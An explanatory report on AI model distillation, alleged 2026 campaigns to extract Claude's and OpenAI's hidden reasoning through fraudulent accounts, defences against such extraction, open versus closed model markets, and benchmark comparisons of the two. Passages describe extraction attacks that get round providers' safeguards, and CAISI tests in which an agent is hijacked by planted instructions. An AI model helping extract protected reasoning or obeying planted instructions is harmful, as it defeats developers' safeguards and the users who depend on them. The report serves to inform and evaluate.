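ChatGPT's answers in 2023 often opened with an overview, continued with a list and closed with a summary. Such patterns appear in thousands of a student model's training examples, whereas a particular fact may appear once or not at all. There are also far fewer patterns than facts to learn, and learning the capital of Tanzania does not help a model name the capital of Bolivia. The base model could already write lists, so training only had to make them more likely.

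Gudibande and colleagues measured how completely ChatGPT's habits transferred to LLaMA. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent rate at which a second answer from ChatGPT also used a list. The share of its answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent.

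The same training used 150 million tokens, too little text to teach much about the world. LLaMA was trained on about a trillion. Examples beyond the student's knowledge can also do harm. If the teacher correctly names an obscure singer and the name is new to the student, the student mostly learns to answer such questions by confidently giving a name. One of the Berkeley student models compared two learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT and got the comparison completely wrong.

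ChatGPT's caution also transferred to its imitators. It avoided offensive text and refused some requests, and the imitators became less toxic as they trained on more of its answers. But Anthropic warned in 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Both can be true because a student learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals. General conversations will include some, unlike a dataset of only working code.

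### What reasoning traces changed

The imitation models of 2023 were trained on finished answers. Reasoning models, which developers began to release in late 2024, write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student model trained on these traces learns from the steps the teacher wrote to reach its answer as well as from the answer itself.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much distillation could help smaller models when it released R1 in January 2025. It had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It then used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these smaller models included four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion.

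*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the student with 7 billion weights solved 55.5 per cent of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, and the one with 14 billion solved 69.7 per cent. On mathematics, even the smallest student beat models without reasoning training. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that depends more on knowledge, the 7-billion and 14-billion students scored 49.1 and 59.1 per cent. DeepSeek trained the students by imitation alone and expected reinforcement learning to raise their scores further.

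DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on small models, and distillation worked better. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model finds itself. If a small model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, it takes a great deal of computation to produce each useful training signal. A trace from a stronger model supplies a complete solution, and every token in it contributes to the training.

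These results contradict the Berkeley study less sharply than they seem to. Much of what a trace demonstrates is method, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. Methods, like style, recur across problems, so a student model can learn them from a modest number of examples. The base models were also much better than LLaMA and probably already contained most of the mathematics.

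DeepSeek had full access to its teacher's traces, but customers of closed models usually see a summary at most. Anthropic measured the difference this makes by training students of Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix real faults in software, a student trained on the full traces scored 80.4 per cent and one trained on summaries scored 71.8. The student trained on summaries therefore had about 44 per cent more failures, but its score was still high. OpenAI found an effect in the same direction in programming and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

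### Students that beat their teachers

By 2026 it was no longer safe to assume, as Gudibande and colleagues had, that the teacher's ability sets a rough upper limit on an imitator's. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) compared Z.ai's GLM 5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, in ten scenarios where a model had to find and exploit a security hole without help. GLM 5.1 did better overall, and the models could not have memorised the holes because they were not public. A small Qwen model also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios, and a compressed version of it can run on a laptop.

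The comparison covers only ten scenarios in one field, and Lebovic adds that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 both beat GLM 5.1. It shows a student model beating its teacher only if Z.ai did distil Opus 4.6. Another possible explanation for the result is that Anthropic trains its models to be careful with hacking tasks, which could lower their scores.

A student can still surpass its teacher by ordinary methods. A distiller can keep only the traces that led to correct answers, combine several teachers, or follow distillation with reinforcement learning. The teacher can also help with this last step. Anthropic alleges that some competitors used Claude to generate reinforcement learning tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. A grader only needs to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one.

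### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee in writing that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

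| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | What the requests were meant to extract |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 151 million | The reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

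Anthropic says it linked the first three campaigns to the companies through network addresses, account details and the timing of requests. Thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts look suspicious, even though each one may look innocent on its own. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and mixed it with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

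On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises it as accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He named no companies, and he acknowledged that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

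Later accusations were more specific. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its leading model, but researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, dating from early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated the models but had not broken its encryption or entered its databases. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company offered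 no hard evidence for this link.

### How much the copying contributed

Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the companies gained. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the samples it used to train the small models it distilled from R1. The 151 million attributed to Alibaba are almost 190 times the number of those samples, but one programming task may take dozens of exchanges. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that quantity is a crude guide because outputs from a strong model sometimes make the model trained on them worse. Finding out which outputs help, and how to combine them with other data, is itself a research problem.

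Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in July that distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. In a statement published by Anthropic and prompted partly by an industry letter supporting open-weight models, he argued that distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch and lets these developers partly escape the limits of chip controls. His estimate is plausible, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question and the public evidence cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the developers' own research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the September disclosures did not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

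### China's reply and the terms of service

The public replies came mainly from the Chinese government. On 9 September, a spokesperson for the commerce ministry called the American charges groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted on them. The ministry considers distillation a neutral technique used worldwide, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in a letter in June, had not responded to the Global Times's request for comment when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

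The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies acknowledged that it is a legitimate technique. That does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. No law specifically prohibited distillation when *How to catch a distilled model* appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms, and perhaps sue. Neither threat does much to deter a foreign company that uses false names, and the terms probably don't bind someone who only gathers conversations that other people have posted. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would authorise sanctions, according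 to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

### Protecting the traces

In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could also help to solve the problem, as Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimated from early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. 许 describes three layers of defence:

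1. Restrictions on how customers can handle reasoning traces make it harder to recover the hidden text. New accounts, for example, can no longer edit the record of a conversation with some of the newest models.
2. Software classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. Anthropic puts their rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent.
3. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits on use and must pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of an attack.

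In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported similar progress. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures suggest that sellers can protect traces without making their products useless, which weakens the argument that closed models can be copied cheaply. But the companies took these measurements themselves, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. The defences also don't protect data that distillers have already collected, and sellers must still give paying customers final answers, from which a student model can learn a good deal.

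Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. Some developers had to change their software, and a wrongly blocked request still costs money. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the model's reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic, since distillers pay like anyone else.

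Anthropic urged other companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about attacks, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Such cooperation can't prevent distillation from reasoning models whose weights are already public, because anyone with enough hardware can run a model like R1 and collect as many of its traces as they like. R1 is, however, a weaker teacher than the closed models of 2026.

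## Did closed developers have a lasting advantage?

In spring 2023, a Google researcher wrote an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead of free models. Someone shared it anonymously on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) confirmed that it was genuine and published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers and profits, such as a patent, a famous brand or the trouble of changing supplier. The memo gave one employee's opinion, not Google's position. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they asked.

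### The argument of the memo

The author had watched students and volunteers turn the leaked LLaMA into a series of chat assistants in about six weeks, and reasoned from three premises:

1. Small models that people tune cheaply are already nearly as good as the giant closed ones.
2. Small models also improve faster, because a new version takes less than a day and about $100.
3. People will not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one is comparable in quality.

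If so, closed developers would have no lasting advantage. The author advised Google to publish small models itself and profit from owning the platform others build on, as it does with Chrome and Android.

The author cited tests with human judges as evidence of the open models' quality. People who compared ChatGPT with Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost $100 to train, preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. In another test, people preferred OpenAssistant's model 48.3 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 51.7 per cent.

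The argument about speed relied on LoRA, a method that stores a change to a model in a small adapter. Adapters can be added together. Two adapters of rank 8 produce a combined change of rank up to 16, and several hundred could produce a change of full rank, so many small improvements by different people might accumulate in one model. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch loses these improvements. The author also doubted that secrecy would help, since Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors.

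### Data, habits and the cost of the base model

The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert replied the same month in his newsletter with *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*. He agreed that the models themselves were not a moat but thought data and habits were.

The data he meant were users' prompts. His rule of thumb was that a good assistant needs at least 10,000 written answers and 100,000 comparisons between answers, all for prompts like those of real users. Developers can rarely collect such prompts from the web, and he judged only about half of those in the public ShareGPT conversations to be useful. He guessed that OpenAI and Google might each receive 100,000 prompts a day, along with a record of how each user behaved. As for habits, he estimated that a product must be about ten times better before the average person switches to it. He added that ChatGPT and Google's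 Bard were free, so most people were not choosing between a paid model and a free one.

Another objection is that the cheap tuning of 2023 relied on the money Meta had already spent on LLaMA. Lambert attributed the open models' recent progress mainly to this better base model, and noted that most of the new assistants had been trained on OpenAI's outputs. Hobbyists could release a new version every week, but they would eventually need someone to pay for another base model.

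Artzi makes a newer version of the objection in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, arguing that if the allegations of distillation are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". The Chinese state may also be paying some of the costs, though outsiders cannot measure how much.

Companies have so far kept publishing expensive base models, but the supply depends on their willingness to continue, which the memo took for granted.

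### Open models caught up by getting bigger

Small tuned models were not nearly as good as ChatGPT in May 2023. The Berkeley experiments on imitation, published that month, showed that they had copied its style much better than its knowledge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later compared models of that period on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Llama 2, released two months after the memo with 70 billion weights, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights closed this gap a year later. Meta had trained it from scratch, an approach the memo's author had called "the hard path".

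The prediction about speed was more accurate, although open developers have mostly been fast at following closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes a research advance and takes the lead, then other developers work out how it was done and catch up. They find that each cycle has taken about half as long as the one before. Cheap adapters still work well for fitting a model to a particular job, but nobody has built a frontier model by stacking them.

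Some advances may also be getting harder to copy. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* (Lambert, March 2026) argues that many of the most impressive gains in closed models do not show up on public benchmarks. Progress on software agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, depends heavily on the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. A company can hide those tasks more easily than its model's answers.

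### What buyers chose in 2025

If the memo's author was right, customers should have moved to open-weight models once these were comparable in quality. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tested this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from most major developers. OpenRouter suits the test because habit should matter less there than elsewhere. A buyer can switch models by changing one string of text (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026).

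Nagle and Yue collected the daily use and price of each model from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Weighted by use, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90 per cent as high on the science test GPQA. Yet closed models processed about 80 per cent of the tokens and earned about 96 per cent of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million, while DeepSeek's, which earned the most among open models, earned $76,000.

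To separate the effect of openness from those of price and quality, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation to the models' use in July:

log(tokens) = a + b · log(price) + c · (benchmark scores) + d · (open or closed)

The estimate of d ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, depending on the benchmarks included. Since e⁻¹·⁰ is 0.37 and e⁻²·¹ is 0.12, an open model received 63 to 88 per cent less use than a closed model with the same price and scores. The effect was statistically significant in some versions of the equation but not all. It is also only a correlation, since fame or reliability could also explain it.

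Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that seemed to be a bad buy. Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, for example, although Qwen scored 75 per cent on GPQA to GPT-4.1's 67 and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. For each week of the summer, they calculated what buyers would have paid if everyone using such a closed model had switched to an open one that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark. The average price would have fallen by about 70 per cent. Applied to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, that gives savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other assumptions give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

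The $24.8 billion is best read as a measure of how much buyers' choices depended on things other than price and test scores. It is extrapolated from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 per cent of the market. Buyers could also have made some of the saving by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. Some may have had good reasons to prefer GPT-4.1, such as software tuned to its quirks, fewer errors in daily use, or a supplier to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue list these possibilities alongside mistakes, such as the belief that a Chinese model sends data to China even when it runs on the user's own computers. They cannot tell from their data which reasons matter most.

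*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, covered 100 trillion tokens and also found that price explained little of the difference in use between models. A model that was 10 per cent cheaper was used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. The study compares different models, so it does not show what happens when one developer cuts its price.

### How usage changed in 2026

Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

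| On OpenRouter | May to September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | November 2026 (OpenRouter) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 21 per cent | 73 to 78 per cent |
| Open-weight share of spending | 4 per cent | Just over a quarter |
| Price of a closed token relative to an open one | About 6 times | About 8 to 10 times, as the shares imply |

The figures for 2026 come from a vendor and cover only its own customers. Vercel, which runs a competing service, reported a similar change, with open-weight models processing 56 per cent of its tokens in August, their first majority (Kitson 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Neither company's data include people who use ChatGPT directly, among whom habit is probably strongest, or people who run a model on their own machines.

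Counting tokens also exaggerates the change. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21 per cent of its requests. Much of the traffic that moved to open models was therefore repeated text, which is cheap to process.

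Still, the open models' share of spending rose about sixfold. OpenRouter's explanation is that only a few laboratories had models that worked well as agents at the start of 2026, and that open-weight models became good enough during the year. If so, some buyers who seemed to be overpaying in 2025 were paying for an ability that GPQA does not measure, and they switched to open models once those offered it for less. This supports the memo's claim about customers, if "comparable" means comparable at the buyer's own task.

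Many buyers nevertheless keep paying for closed models. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 as the most used model in the week to 7 December, with 77.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with 9.8 trillion, over twice as many as the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, although free offers usually limit use. Total spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4 times between early January and late November, so closed developers' revenue there must have grown at least sixfold, even with a smaller share.

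### Prices

Prices have fallen steeply since the memo. When GPT-4 launched in March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for it. In November 2025 it charged $1.25 for the much more capable GPT-5, as Nagle and Yue record. On OpenRouter, the average price customers paid per million tokens fell 84 per cent, from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November.

Open weights push prices down because any company with enough hardware can compete to sell access to the same model. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 was available through five channels at the same price, which Anthropic probably set. In the summer of 2025 open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, and closed ones $1.86.

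Competition from open models accounts for only part of the fall in 2026. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on OpenRouter's study, gives the platform's own breakdown. The largest share, 33 per cent, came from caching, which lets a host store text the model has already processed and charge much less when an agent sends it again. Customers' switch to cheaper open-weight models contributed 28 per cent, and the growing proportion of input, which costs less than output, contributed 16 per cent. The average price therefore fell partly because customers bought a different mix of tokens, and the list price of a typical model fell by much less than 84 per cent.

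This breakdown leaves out any discount that closed developers gave because open models existed. Nagle and Yue think cheap alternatives probably hold down the prices of closed models, but they did not measure the effect. Closed developers also compete with one another, which would have lowered prices anyway.

### The DeepSeek-R1 shock

In January 2025, DeepSeek gave investors reason to consider the memo's argument when it released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's best. On 27 January, a week after the release, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 17 per cent, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could make such a model cheaply and give it away, closed laboratories would struggle to charge for theirs and the industry would need fewer chips.

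The shares of companies tied to AI investment soon recovered, and Cloutier and colleagues add that practically nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The fall therefore reflected a guess about the future, and the part about chips assumed that cheaper models would reduce spending. On OpenRouter, spending instead rose to about 8.3 times its early January level by late November 2026, as customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens at 16 per cent of the price. That growth may be ending, because weekly spending has not kept up with use since early October.

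*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that long-term bond yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed model releases, which suggests that investors expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently. But the yields had begun to diverge nearly two weeks before the releases, so something else may have caused the difference.

### Revenue and profit

Anthropic had revenue of $4.7 billion between January and March 2026 and $11.6 billion over the next three months, according to Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that most of this came from customers who pay by the token. Open-weight models compete most directly with this part of the business. OpenAI's revenue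 rose by nearly half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

The two companies' totals are not directly comparable. When a customer spends a dollar on tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Under either method, sales this large are incompatible with the memo's prediction, at least for its first three and a half years.

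Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost it much more than its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, which is only 3.5 per cent of sales but slightly more than the operating loss. Competitors' lower prices may have forced some of these cuts, though the filing does not separate open competitors from closed ones.

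OpenAI is much further from making a profit. Its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). In October it reported annualised revenue (a year's total at the current pace) of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in the following two months.

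Neither company's accounts show that open models caused these losses, since both spend enormous sums on computing. But their spending commitments leave them exposed to falling prices. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Williams calculates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for it. To earn that much, Anthropic needs customers to keep paying several times the price of an open model.

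### Who leads

Closed laboratories have introduced each major advance since 2023, including reasoning models and reliable coding agents, and they still earn most of the money. Their position now seems to depend less on always having the best model and more on the products built around their models. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 might score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own tests. They kept using Fable 5 for daily work, partly because they preferred Anthropic's software and partly because they did not trust benchmarks to reflect real work.

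Investment researchers at PitchBook make an argument about companies similar to Lambert's about consumers' habits. They estimate that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that companies that have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into their systems for testing and releasing software will not readily replace it. Lambert's argument from data is harder to assess because developers have since learned to generate much of their training material with models.

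Chinese developers have taken the lead in open-weight models from Meta, which the memo's author called the one clear winner. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and they account for 83 per cent of all open-weight tokens there, according to 凤凰网科技. Hosting companies that train no frontier models of their own have also grown large. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

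Lambert now expects both sides to do well. In Interconnects in 2026, he predicted that the leading closed laboratories would become an oligopoly, much like today's cloud computing companies. He expected open models to create more value in total, but spread over many firms with thinner margins.

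## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed model. Researchers express the gap either as a lag in months or as a difference in test scores.

### Lag in time and gap in score

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Suppose an open model with score S comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then

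lag = D − T

The gap in score is the distance from the open model to the best closed model on the market today:

gap = (best closed score today) − S

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard benchmarks. No earlier open-weight model had scored as high. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level in early March, so *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the lag at 3.4 months. The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60, which is 9 points more than GLM-5.2.

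Over those 3.4 months, the best closed score rose by about 2.6 points a month. If closed developers had advanced twice as fast, the same lag would have left GLM-5.2 about 18 points behind. The gap in score can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same.

Index scores are comparable only while the tests stay the same. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave 54 points to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 60 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Seven weeks later, the newer GLM-5.2 led all open models with only 51, because Artificial Analysis had evidently changed the index in between.

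The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models over a longer period using another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so by then the lag was 93 days.

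Estimates of the lag on release days are shorter than averages over a whole period, because the lag grows between releases. For example, if an open developer publishes a model every 90 days, and each one is 60 days behind closed models when it comes out, the lag grows from 60 days to 150 before the next release and averages 105.

### Six measurements of GLM-5.2

Several groups, including two government bodies, tested GLM-5.2, so it is a good model for comparing methods. The table draws on *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and benchmark runs by Cloutier and colleagues.

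| Measured by | What they tested | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | 15 benchmarks of hacking, software, science and mathematics | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four benchmarks of work by agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
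| AISI | A simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

CAISI combined its 15 benchmarks with a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the same S-shaped function that OpenAI used to train its reward model. CAISI fitted the abilities of 35 models and the difficulties of all the tasks together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it ten times out of eleven.

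AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks are suited to someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require ten years of experience. The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled.

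DeepSeek's V4-Pro also trailed closed models by more on the long attack than on the short tasks. It was five months behind on the tasks, but in the attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. Open models may therefore trail further on long pieces of work. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

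CAISI also tested how GLM-5.2 handles dangerous requests and hijacking attempts, which capability scores don't measure. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. When GLM-5.2 ran as an agent, CAISI found it harder to hijack with planted instructions than other open-weight models, though easier than closed American ones.

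### Averages over many models

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points.

For each day of the later period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because every score is uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

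This rule is lenient, because an open model that is probably worse can still pass. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the two models' ranges overlap so much that K2.6 could count as its equal. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The stricter rule is closer to what most people would mean by catching up, and the six-month lag agrees with CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2.

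A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not published. The study divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each step and the first open model doing so. Most benchmarks lacked results for some important models, so the study relied on judgements, most of them made by Claude Opus 4.7, about whether a missing model would have passed a step first.

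### Public and private tests

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training text. Developers can also train for the test deliberately, and Cloutier and colleagues note that it is easy to build reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's. Epoch thinks open developers plausibly do more of this than closed ones, which would make its estimate of the lag too short.

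Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| CAISI's scores, per cent | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
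| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Near the top of a scale, a gap of a few points can be a large difference, so it is fairer to compare odds of success. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on the private PortBench, as one would expect if Z.ai had trained its model for the public test. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both, so GLM-5.2 did no worse against that model on the private test. The two tests also demand different skills. PortBench is good evidence that Z.ai's claim was too generous, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from leaked questions.

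Private tests can also be unfair to open models. Testers who want to protect their questions often avoid a Chinese developer's service and use another host, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

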